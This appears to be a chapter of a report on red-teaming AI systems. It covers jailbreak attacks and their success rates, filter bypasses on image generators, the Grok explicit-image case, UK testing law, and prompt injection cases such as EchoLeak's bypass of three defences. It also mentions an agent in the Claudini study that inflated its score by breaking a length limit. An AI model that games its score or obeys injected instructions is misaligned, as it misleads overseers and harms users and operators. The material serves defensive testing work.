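Here, success depends almost entirely on the number of attempts. If each version has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Requests differ in p, and the average over many requests appeared to follow a power law, a regular curve that would let testers predict the result of many attempts from a few. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law and attributes a reported change in the curve at large N to the limited size of the datasets.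 Forecasts for ten times as many attempts therefore deserve some caution.

**Agents that design attacks.** In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent writes the algorithm that computes the attack, whereas in PAIR a language model writes the attack itself. The researchers gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, 33 earlier methods related to GCG and their results, along with a scoring program and a fixed computing budget. The agent read the results, proposed a variant, programmed it, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next one. One run consisted of about 100 such experiments.

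The researchers had an agent use a single harmful request to develop attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that serves as a filter. They then tested the attacks on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new attack got 80% of them past the filter, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier attack. A second, independent run reached 75%. These figures measure how often the filter failed, not how often a model behind it would have given a harmful answer.

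Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods. The few new ideas were mainly about what to do when a search gets stuck. In a separate test, the agent did much worse when it started with GCG alone instead of the full library. It also needed supervision. Late in one run against the filter, it began to improve its score by exceeding the length limit for the added string and trying many random starting points, which did not help on new requests.

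*Claudini* argues that defenders should treat this kind of automated research as the minimum test of a new defence. That is reasonable for developers, who have full access to their own models. Outsiders can use the attacks directly only on models with published weights, because the algorithms need gradients from the target. The results also weaken the impression that gradient-guided search had little room left to improve. They do not contradict Rando and colleagues on human attackers, because the comparison included only automated methods.

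| Method | Search space | Feedback | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human conversation | Ways of asking, often over several messages | The replies, as a person understands them | Ordinary account | Expert time |
| GCG (2023) | Strings of tokens added to a request | Gradients and the probability of an agreeing opening | Weights of the target or of a substitute | About 256,000 queries per request in Chao and colleagues' test |
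| PAIR (2023) | Readable prompts | The reply and the judge's score | Queries | At most 90 queries per request |
| Best-of-N (2024) | Random variations of a request | Whether an attempt succeeded | Queries | Many queries |
| Claudini (2026) | Attack algorithms | Scores of earlier algorithms | Weights | A computing cluster, then the cost of each attack |

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products, but the pattern is still instructive. The table gives percentage success rates for six of the models. CodeAttacker hides the request in a programming task, ActorBreaker spreads it over several turns, and ReNeLLM embeds it in an apparently harmless task.

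| | PAIR | Best-of-N | CodeAttacker | ActorBreaker | ReNeLLM | Average of all 13 | Highest of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 67.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 (2024) | 54.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 | 69.5 | 86.5 | 61.6 | 99.0 |
| o1-mini (2024) | 16.5 | 3.5 | 33.0 | 53.0 | 68.5 | 16.8 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 14.0 | 4.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 79.5 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
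| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 54.5 | 4.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 23.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 80.0 | 10.0 | 80.0 | 64.5 | 81.0 | 61.8 | 95.0 |

Xu and colleagues see a large improvement in recent models, which they suggest comes from training models to reason about safety rules before answering, more outside testing and layered safeguards. But in their results, release date seems to be a poor guide to how well a model does. Qwen3-235B did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and worse than Qwen2.5-Max, an earlier model from the same developer, which averaged 35.1%.

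Differences between developers were already large in 2023 and 2024. PAIR succeeded on about half of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but on only 3% and 0% of requests to two Claude models. In the later tests, the averages across methods understate how vulnerable the more resistant models are, because attackers do not choose methods at random. The best of the 13 methods worked on at least 64% of requests for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average was 23%, but a company using it would be much more vulnerable than that to attackers who had found ReNeLLM.

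An attack's average over models can be misleading in the same way. LLM-Adaptive, which uses the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, averaged about 58%, but it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four. Xu and colleagues measure how unevenly an attack's success is spread across models with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of each model's share of the total success. With ten models, the index is 0.10 if the attack succeeds equally on all of them and 1 if it succeeds on only one. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16, about what equal success on six models alone would give. ActorBreaker scored 0.11.

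CodeAttacker is a fixed format that takes no feedback from the target. It used about 900 tokens per attack on a small Llama model and took 15 seconds. LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens, nearly 500 times as many, for an average success rate only three percentage points higher. PAIR used 74,000 and was slightly less successful than CodeAttacker. These figures support what Microsoft's red team had said from experience, that simple attacks often do as well as elaborate ones. But the simplest attack, Best-of-N, had the lowest average success rate of the 13, at 18%, although more attempts would raise it.

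Xu and colleagues also measure stability by repeating attacks ten times on each of 12 questions. LLM-Adaptive and CodeAttacker varied least, and ReNeLLM, which had the highest average success, varied most. The stability scores are hard to interpret because an attack that fails all ten times counts as just as stable as one that always succeeds.

Xu and colleagues tested whether jailbreak prompts transfer between models by building them against four models and trying them on three others. LLM-Adaptive's prompts worked 43% of the time and Best-of-N's 4%. PAIR's prompts worked more often on the new models than on the ones it had attacked, and the ratio of the two success rates averaged 1.34. The researchers think this happens when the first model has stronger safeguards than the second. A developer's model may therefore be vulnerable to attacks refined against another developer's well-defended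 model.

The earlier results suggest that readable prompts transfer between models better than strings of tokens. In Chao and colleagues' tests, PAIR's readable prompts that had succeeded on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's strings. On GPT-3.5, however, GCG's strings worked 57% of the time and PAIR's prompts 52%. Zou and colleagues reported rates far above 4% for OpenAI's models in 2023, but they had optimised each string on several models at once and tested an earlier version of GPT-4.

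### The effect of several turns

Many researchers report that attacks spread over a conversation can succeed where single messages fail. *M2S* cites work in which people using several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, against defences that had kept automated single-turn attacks below 10%. *AutoAdv* (2025), which automates the conversation, reports a success rate of 86% within five turns, compared with 35% in one. In *MultiBreak* (2026), prompts that look harmless alone became effective attacks as part of a dialogue. Xu and colleagues favour the explanation that developers train refusals mostly on short exchanges.

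But a five-turn attack also gives the attacker five chances to learn from the model's replies. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a higher success rate may come from better prompts, a better way of choosing the next move, or a larger search budget. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the format by presenting the same attacks in one turn and over several. The average success rates were nearly equal, at 24.1% for several turns and 21.0% for one.

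Those averages combine opposite patterns. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single prompt, and some worked only as a single prompt. A tester who uses only one format will therefore miss failures, and the ones missed will depend on the model. The large gains in *AutoAdv* probably come more from feedback and extra attempts than from the multi-turn format.

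The defences that Xu and colleagues tested on two small open models were also less effective against attacks spread over several turns. They measured each defence by the share of successful attacks it removed. The best, Hidden State Guard, checks the model's internal activity for signs of an attack. It removed at least 96% of successes for 11 of the 13 attacks, but only 32% and 46% on the two models for ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack. It was also weaker against Multijail, which exploits gaps in how models handle different languages.

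LlamaGuard, a filter model, blocked over 99% of the LLM-Adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on both models, but only 25% of such PAIR attacks on one model and none on the other. A developer who tested the filter only with LLM-Adaptive would have thought it nearly perfect. Even the result for Hidden State Guard is provisional, because Xu and colleagues say defences of this type still need testing against adaptive attacks.

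## Testing image generators

The retailer's assistant can also make pictures. Suppose a customer uploads a photograph of herself and asks to see herself in one of the shop's winter coats, and the generator returns a picture in which the coat hangs open over bare skin. The shop has made a degrading picture of a real person, but the definitions of a jailbreak do not fit, because she did not attack the system or ask for anything a safeguard should refuse.

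Someone else might try to get the same picture on purpose, using a photograph of a colleague. Testers need to cover both cases, and it helps to know which part of the system let the picture through.

### From the request to the picture

Most of the generators attacked in published work are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The user's words pass through other parts of the product before guiding these steps.

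A prompt filter first checks the request. The simplest filters compare it with a list of banned words, while others use a classifier, a model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. In some chat products, a language model then rewrites the request to add detail, and it may refuse the request or tone it down. A text encoder converts the resulting text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The image model uses the embedding to generate a picture. Its developer may have changed the model so that it no longer draws certain things, which researchers call concept removal. Finally, the system can check the finished picture and withhold it.

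| Stage | How a harmful request can fail there | What an outside tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The filter rejects the wording | An error and no picture |
| Rewriting | The language model refuses or softens the request | A refusal in words, or a milder picture |
| Text encoder | The embedding loses the meaning of the words | A picture of something else |
| Image model | The model cannot draw the thing well | A poor or unrelated picture |
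| Concept removal | The words no longer lead to the thing | A picture with the thing missing |
| Picture check | The check withholds the result | A black or missing picture |

*Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes refusals, blocks and sanitised pictures as signals, and criticises earlier attacks for making too little use of the differences between them. Even a careful outsider will misread some of these signals, because a milder picture than the one requested could result from prompt rewriting, concept removal or the model misunderstanding the request.

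Anyone with access to the logs can check whether the rewriting step or the image model caused the problem. If the rewriting step added the word "glamorous" to the coat request, the retailer could probably fix the problem by changing that step's instructions. If the image model drew bare skin from neutral wording, the retailer would have to add a check or find another supplier, because it only rents the model.

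### Getting past the filter with the picture intact

The first well-known study of these safeguards examined Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI released publicly in August 2022. Its safety filter checked finished pictures using CLIP, an OpenAI model that gives pictures and texts comparable embeddings. The filter compared each picture with 17 fixed concepts and blacked it out if its similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold. The filter's code was public, but the developers had published the concepts only as embeddings.

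In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) identified the filter's hidden concepts, which were stored as numbers, by running a long list of likely words through CLIP and looking for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were about nudity or sex, so the filter did not block violence or gore. The filter also had three hidden concepts for depictions of children, and it became stricter when a picture resembled them.

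The filter was also unreliable on the content it did cover. Many innocent details could move a picture far enough from the forbidden concepts to pass, and one prompt of this kind got past the filter about half the time. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen pictures are too few for a reliable rate, but this fault would matter to a shop that sells swimwear.

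Rando and colleagues reported their findings to Stable Diffusion's developers, as penetration testers do. The developers explained that they had hidden the filter's list of blocked concepts to spare users the explicit terms. The researchers thought this secrecy did more harm than good, because companies building on Stable Diffusion could not tell that they needed a separate filter for violence.

A year later Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, automated the search for prompts that get past a filter. Their definition of success has two conditions. Let F(P) = 1 mean that the filter blocks the original prompt P. A changed prompt P′ succeeds only if

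F(P′) = 0, and the picture from P′ shows what P asked for.

Without the second condition, a harmless request, such as one for a picture of a kitten, would count as a successful attack. The condition matters in practice because a disguised word may get past the filter but lose its meaning in the text encoder, so the model draws something harmless. Text jailbreaks have a similar problem when a model stops refusing but writes nothing useful.

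The SneakyPrompt program replaces the sensitive words in a prompt with other strings of characters and sends the result to the generator. It receives a penalty if the filter blocks the prompt and a reward if the generator returns an image, and the reward grows with the image's similarity to the original prompt. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and a text encoder running on their own computer, which can differ from the target's encoder.

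Yang and colleagues tested their attack, SneakyPrompt, against six filters on Stable Diffusion. One filter blocked only cats and dogs, so that they could demonstrate the attack with inoffensive pictures. SneakyPrompt got past the filters 96% of the time on average, with about 15 queries per prompt. On OpenAI's DALL·E 2, whose filter they could not inspect, it succeeded 57% of the time with about 24 queries. The models tested are now several generations old.

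A comparison with TextBugger, an older attack on text classifiers, shows why the definition needs both conditions. Both attacks got every prompt past Stable Diffusion's own filter, but TextBugger's pictures differed more from the intended ones. TextBugger scored 166 and SneakyPrompt 108 on FID, a measure of how much two sets of pictures differ, with lower scores meaning a closer match.

Testers without access to a product's internals can reuse successful prompts to guess whether its filter checks the text or the picture. In tests, a prompt that had once passed a text filter always passed again, because the text had not changed. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, which checks the picture, reused prompts worked only 69% of the time, because new random noise produces a new picture. On DALL·E 2 they worked 100% of the time, which would fit a filter that acts mainly on the text. Since the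 same prompt can produce different pictures, anyone reporting a picture failure should say how many pictures they generated.

More recent attacks reword the prompt but keep it readable. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compares six other methods with its own, which describes the forbidden content indirectly. The table gives success rates as scored by an image classifier.

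| Safeguard | Six other attacks | Metaphor attack |
|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 14–38% | 74% |
| Text classifier | 4–53% | 80% |
| Image classifier | 71–86% | 89% |
| CLIP-based picture check | 70–83% | 88% |
| Text classifier and CLIP-based picture check together | 3–49% | 79% |

The text classifier would have looked excellent if judged on most of the older attacks alone. The picture checks stopped few attacks of any type, so adding one to the text classifier barely helped. This is a problem for the retailer because a request for a winter coat contains nothing for a text filter to flag, which leaves the picture check as the only safeguard. The rates come from the inventors of the new attack, who had an incentive to choose conditions that favored it, but the picture checks were also weak against the other six methods.

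### Removing a concept from the model

Users can delete the filter on a model with published weights. Yang and colleagues switched off Stable Diffusion's filter to obtain pictures for comparison. Developers have therefore tried to change what the model can generate, either by retraining it or by steering it away from a concept during generation. Rando and colleagues thought that leaving unwanted pictures out of the training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any filter on the output. In the metaphor study, defences inside the model reduced attack success more consistently than external filters did.

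A test of concept removal has to establish whether the model has lost the concept or only stopped connecting it with the usual words, in which case different wording may bring it back. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023), or P4D, searches for prompts that still produce the unwanted content, and the paper describes it as a way for developers to find such prompts in bulk. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) criticises P4D for needing white-box access to the target and offers an alternative.

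*SteerDiff* (2024), which proposes a defence that steers the model, tested it and several rivals with these attacks. SteerDiff did best against attacks aimed at nudity, and they still succeeded 25% of the time. A company that advertised "nudity removed" on the strength of that result would be overstating it. (*SteerDiff* also calls P4D a black-box attack, contrary to *Ring-A-Bell*, so a reader comparing such results should check what each attack needed and ignore the label.)

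Some harms can't be prevented by removing a single concept from the model. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can still draw red liquid after the concept of blood has been removed. The retailer could not remove bare skin from its generator without also losing the ability to make swimwear pictures. The coat picture is degrading mainly because the woman in it is real and asked for something else.

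### Harmful words inside a picture

Early generators produced garbled lettering, but newer ones can draw whole paragraphs, so an attacker can request harmful text as a picture of a page or a sign. An image filter trained to detect nudity or violence would not flag a page of text. *TYPO* (2026) studies such attacks on commercial generators.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tests the same weakness on seven generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and two of Google's Banana models. Existing image benchmarks focus on what a picture depicts, so the researchers took 150 requests from two lists made for attacking chatbots. The judge in such a test has to read the text in the picture and decide whether it would be harmful on its own. For the retailer, the equivalent failure might be a T-shirt design with a threat printed on it.

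Other recent work treats chatbots and image generators as having the same weaknesses. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) classifies attacks on both in a single scheme and describes successful attacks that spread a request over several messages, wrap it in a story or substitute one material for another. It relies on case studies of a handful of popular models, so its results can't be used to compare products. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) also uses plainly worded attacks, through the public interfaces of products such as Gemini and Sora with their default safety settings. One of its four targets is Stable Diffusion 1.4, the 2022 model that Rando and colleagues examined. A paper's average may not apply to current products if it includes older systems like this one.

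### Harm from ordinary requests

In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public competition to find prompts that look safe but produce harmful pictures. OpenAI had admitted that its early testing of DALL·E 2 had limited coverage of such cases. Between July and October 2023, 214 people typed prompts into a website that returned up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without identifying which model had made each picture. Participants submitted the harmful pictures they found and described the harm and the method.

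Participants submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures, and said they had used "no concrete attack" for half of them. Some prompts worked through resemblance, such as red paint that came out looking like blood. Others worked because the models ignored negation. For example, a request for a minor injury with nothing gory produced a bloody picture. A tester working from a list of forbidden requests would not think to try these prompts.

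The competition cannot show how often ordinary prompts cause failures, because participants were looking for failures and submitted only what they found. One participant also contributed 566 of the pairs, though Quaye and colleagues limited that person's weight in their analysis.

Fourteen professional raters then checked the submissions, with five people rating each one. The table shows how many pictures received each label, and a picture could have more than one label.

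| Harm | Label from participants | Label from at least one rater | Label from at least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violence or gore | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Participants and raters mostly agreed about sexual content, but a majority vote of the raters would have rejected nearly all the stereotypes that participants reported. Quaye and colleagues attribute this disagreement to differences in background and experience, and suspect that the raters were a less varied group than the participants. Participants scored points only when raters found a picture unsafe, so they had little to gain by exaggerating. A report that gives only the majority vote would hide the disagreement.

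Quaye and colleagues also compared the raters with automatic classifiers. They reported that the text classifiers missed 69% of the prompts that people considered unsafe, while the image classifiers missed only 14% of the unsafe pictures. Part of the gap may come from the procedure, since the raters assessed each prompt along with its picture, which may have changed how they read the wording. Still, the gap suggests that testers should judge the picture, regardless of how safe the prompt looks.

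Automatic judges sometimes score the same attack differently. The metaphor study scored attacks with both an image classifier and a model that can interpret pictures. For one attack on the CLIP-based check, the success rate was 70% according to the classifier and 81% according to the other model.

A judge cannot detect some harms from the picture alone. An image classifier can detect bare skin, but it cannot tell whether the person is real or agreed to the picture. A convincing photograph of a politician at an event that never happened may contain nothing offensive, but it causes harm when people believe it. By contrast, a judge can usually recognize a written threat from the text alone.

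To test for the coat failure, the retailer would need photographs of consenting adults of different ages, builds and ethnic backgrounds. Testers would make ordinary requests for ordinary products and generate many pictures for each, as Microsoft's team did when it looked for stereotypes. Reviewers would then compare each result with the original photograph and the request. The reviewers should include the people photographed, who can judge better than a rater whether a picture of them is degrading.

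### The Grok pictures

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, for pictures of people undressed, which appeared publicly. Paul Bouchaud of the organisation AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the pictures contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those appeared to be women. About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

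These figures count what users obtained. They are not attack success rates, because nobody counted the requests that Grok refused. "Minimal attire" could include a picture that someone wanted of themselves on a beach. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and the top age category included 18-year-olds, who are adults. Even with these limits, the findings show harm on a scale that a laboratory test cannot, and that a picture's subject may be someone who never used the product.

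The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, lists the duties Ofcom is examining, including the duty to reassess the risk of illegal content before making any significant change to a service. Adding a tool that edits people's photographs seems to be such a change, and a company could hardly assess the tool's risk without testing it. Ofcom can fine a company up to the greater of £18 million and 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* adds that the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October 2026.

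Ofcom could act because Grok is part of a social network. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* explains that the Online Safety Act did not clearly cover standalone chatbots, a gap the government promised in February 2026 to close.

### What the law allows testers to generate

A tester who got an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material would be creating illegal images, even with good intentions and a contract with the developer. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that it is already a crime to create, possess or distribute such images, including those made with AI.

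The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* goes further by making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator designed for this material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers in general. Ofcom, the intelligence services and people working to prevent or investigate crime have defences, but the accused has to prove the defence, which makes it a poor basis for planning a series of tests.

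The Act separately lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology for its ability to produce such material. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson extends the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the intended testers as technology firms and child-safety charities, which would examine models before release. The government also planned an expert group to prevent leaks, protect sensitive data and support testers who might find the work distressing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

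The Act authorises a red team only if its organisation has permission under the regulations. Without that permission, the older offences still apply. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) reports that the Act became law on 29 April 2026 and would take effect on 29 June, but the official text of August 2026 still marked the generator offence as not in force.

A British authorisation is a defence to British offences, so a company with testers in several countries needs legal advice in each. The laws can differ greatly. Gullon-Scott (2026) contrasts British and US law in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*.

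Developers without authorisation have to rely on indirect evidence. They can search the training data for known abuse images with the help of organisations that are allowed to handle them. They can also run the prompt filter with the image model disconnected and count how many prohibited requests it stops, once lawyers have approved the procedure. This test doesn't show what the image model would draw if a request got past the filter.

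Pictures of adults carry legal risks for testers too. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent. If the retailer's testers used a stranger's photograph to check whether the coat feature could undress people, they might commit this offence.

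## Prompt injection: attacks through the material a system reads

People who jailbreak a chatbot or an image generator type in the attack themselves. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, a web page or a file and wait for somebody else's assistant to read them. The Record describes a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV for the employer's screening system to approve the applicant for interview. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and may never find out why the system approved the applicant.

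Indirect prompt injection attacks a system through the material it reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the operator's instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Perez and Ribeiro with identifying two types of prompt injection in 2022, one that makes a model drop its task for the attacker's and one that makes it reveal its hidden instructions. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect kind in 2023 with concealed text on a web page.

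To tell either kind from a jailbreak, it helps to ask who attacks, who suffers and which rule fails.

| | Jailbreak | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | The user | Someone who can put text where the system will read it |
| Who suffers | Often a person outside the conversation | The operator or its other customers | The user or the operator |
| Which rule fails | The developer's limits on what the model may do | The operator's instructions for this product | The rule that only the user and the operator give orders |
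| At the retailer | A customer obtains a threatening letter | A customer extracts the system prompt | An email triggers a refund |

Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap. A customer who talks the assistant out of its instructions and then obtains the threatening letter has done both, and Reddy and Gujral list "DAN", a well-known role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT, as a prompt injection. Indirect injection is easier to distinguish from a jailbreak because the attacker and the user are different people. The attacker may also want something ordinary. The retailer's assistant issues refunds every day, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to refuse this one.

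### Why models take data for instructions

The model receives the retailer's rules and a stranger's email through the same channel. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

Prompt injection has a similar cause to SQL injection but cannot be fixed the same way. Programmers can protect a database from SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the text from the web form separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains.

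Language models have no mechanism that reliably separates instructions from outside text. Developers can label outside text or train the model to ignore instructions in it, and either may lower the success rate of attacks. But a label is only more tokens in the model's input, and training makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions without ruling it out. Attackers also imitate the kinds of text that models tend to follow. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. The one with the highest success rate inserted text that resembled the model's own reasoning.

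The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore treats these attacks as a risk that will remain, and advises designers to consider the worst that attackers could do with direct access to the model's tools. The NCSC prefers to view the model as a confused deputy, like the retailer's refund tool, with a flaw that nobody can fully fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency adds that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

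### An email that triggers a refund

Suppose the retailer's assistant answers customers' emails. A fraudster buys a coat, keeps it, and sends the shop an email that instructs the assistant to refund the order as returned. The assistant reads the email and calls the refund tool, which issues the refund.

The model mistook a sentence in a customer's email for an instruction from the shop. The refund tool also failed to check that the warehouse had received a coat before paying. Testers can measure these failures separately, as in the earlier test with Ann and Ben, by sending the model the same email repeatedly and by sending the refund command directly to the tool. If the tool refuses the command, the model's error leads only to a confused reply.

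But the check has to cover the right fact. A tool that compares the customer's identity with the owner of the order would stop Ann from claiming Ben's money, but it would still pay this fraudster, who does own the order.

In some cases no permission check helps. Ben logs in and asks the assistant where his parcel is. The assistant reads a message about the delivery, in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send the parcel to another address. The assistant's command passes the check because it runs under Ben's login and Ben is allowed to change the address on his own order, even though he never asked to. Ordinary software could catch this by showing him the new address and waiting for him to confirm it.

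Prompt injection involves the skills of both jailbreak researchers and penetration testers. Jailbreak researchers specialize in finding words that a model will obey. Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, two of the researchers behind the GCG attack, founded Gray Swan, a company that runs public prompt injection contests. Penetration testers know how to trace the resulting damage, such as a lost payment or a leaked file.

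### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The public CVE catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711.

Reddy and Gujral describe an attacker outside the victim's company who cannot use its Copilot and can only email an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot fetches the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions hidden in the email, and places confidential data inside a web address in its answer. The employee's software contacts that address without the employee clicking on it, which delivers the data to the attacker.

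Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limited which sites the page could contact. Aim's researchers got past the classifier by wording the email like normal business correspondence, past the filter by using a form of link it missed, and past the browser rule by routing the request through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. The link filter and the browser rule failed in ways familiar from web security. Someone who tested only what Copilot would write could easily have overlooked the flaw in the browser rule.

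As in the case of Ben's parcel, a permissions check would not have stopped the EchoLeak attack, because the employee was entitled to read the files. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside email from internal documents in the model's input and making access depend on where text came from.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May. EchoLeak showed that the attack was possible against a widely used product, but Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an injected email made the product gather data from the victim's inbox and put it in a link. The victim had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak required no click. Given this earlier case, Reddy and Gujral go too far when they call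 injection attacks before EchoLeak largely theoretical.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a Gmail account. In that attack, the research agent's servers sent the request carrying the data, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have recorded nothing.

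### New attacks and repeated tries

EchoLeak was one flaw in one product. To estimate how often such attacks work, testers need many tasks and a consistent way of counting. In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early attempt, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

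CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich, with tools for email, travel booking, messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had ranked among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's own results.

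The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model, so a buyer who saw only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the details of a particular workplace.

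When CAISI repeated its attacks, the average success rate across the attacker's five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so in some cases the attacks must have failed nearly every time. The average doesn't show this variation, or how greatly the tasks differed in consequence, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

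### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

CAISI had tested only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, for prizes totalling $171,800. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to produce every type of behaviour they targeted.

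The organisers call all of these attempts prompt injection, but many came from participants playing the user. Some sought prohibited text, which makes them jailbreaks. The results separate attacks in the chat from attacks through outside data. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Attacker's aim | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
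| Take a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0 | not tested |
| All | 5.7 | 27.1 |

Indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in every category where the organisers tested both, and the gap was by far the largest for actions. That fits the idea that models learn to resist attacks from users better than attacks in documents. But the direct and indirect scenarios set different tasks, and participants chose where to spend their time, so the table doesn't prove that moving an attack from the chat into an email makes it five times as effective. The organisers report an overall success rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3%.

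In one of the jobs, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and only a sentence in the system prompt forbade it to look up anyone except the current user. As with the retailer's refund tool, a proper check in the software would have stopped the attack whatever the model did. The competition compares how well models keep rules under pressure, but it cannot establish how often a well-built product would fail.

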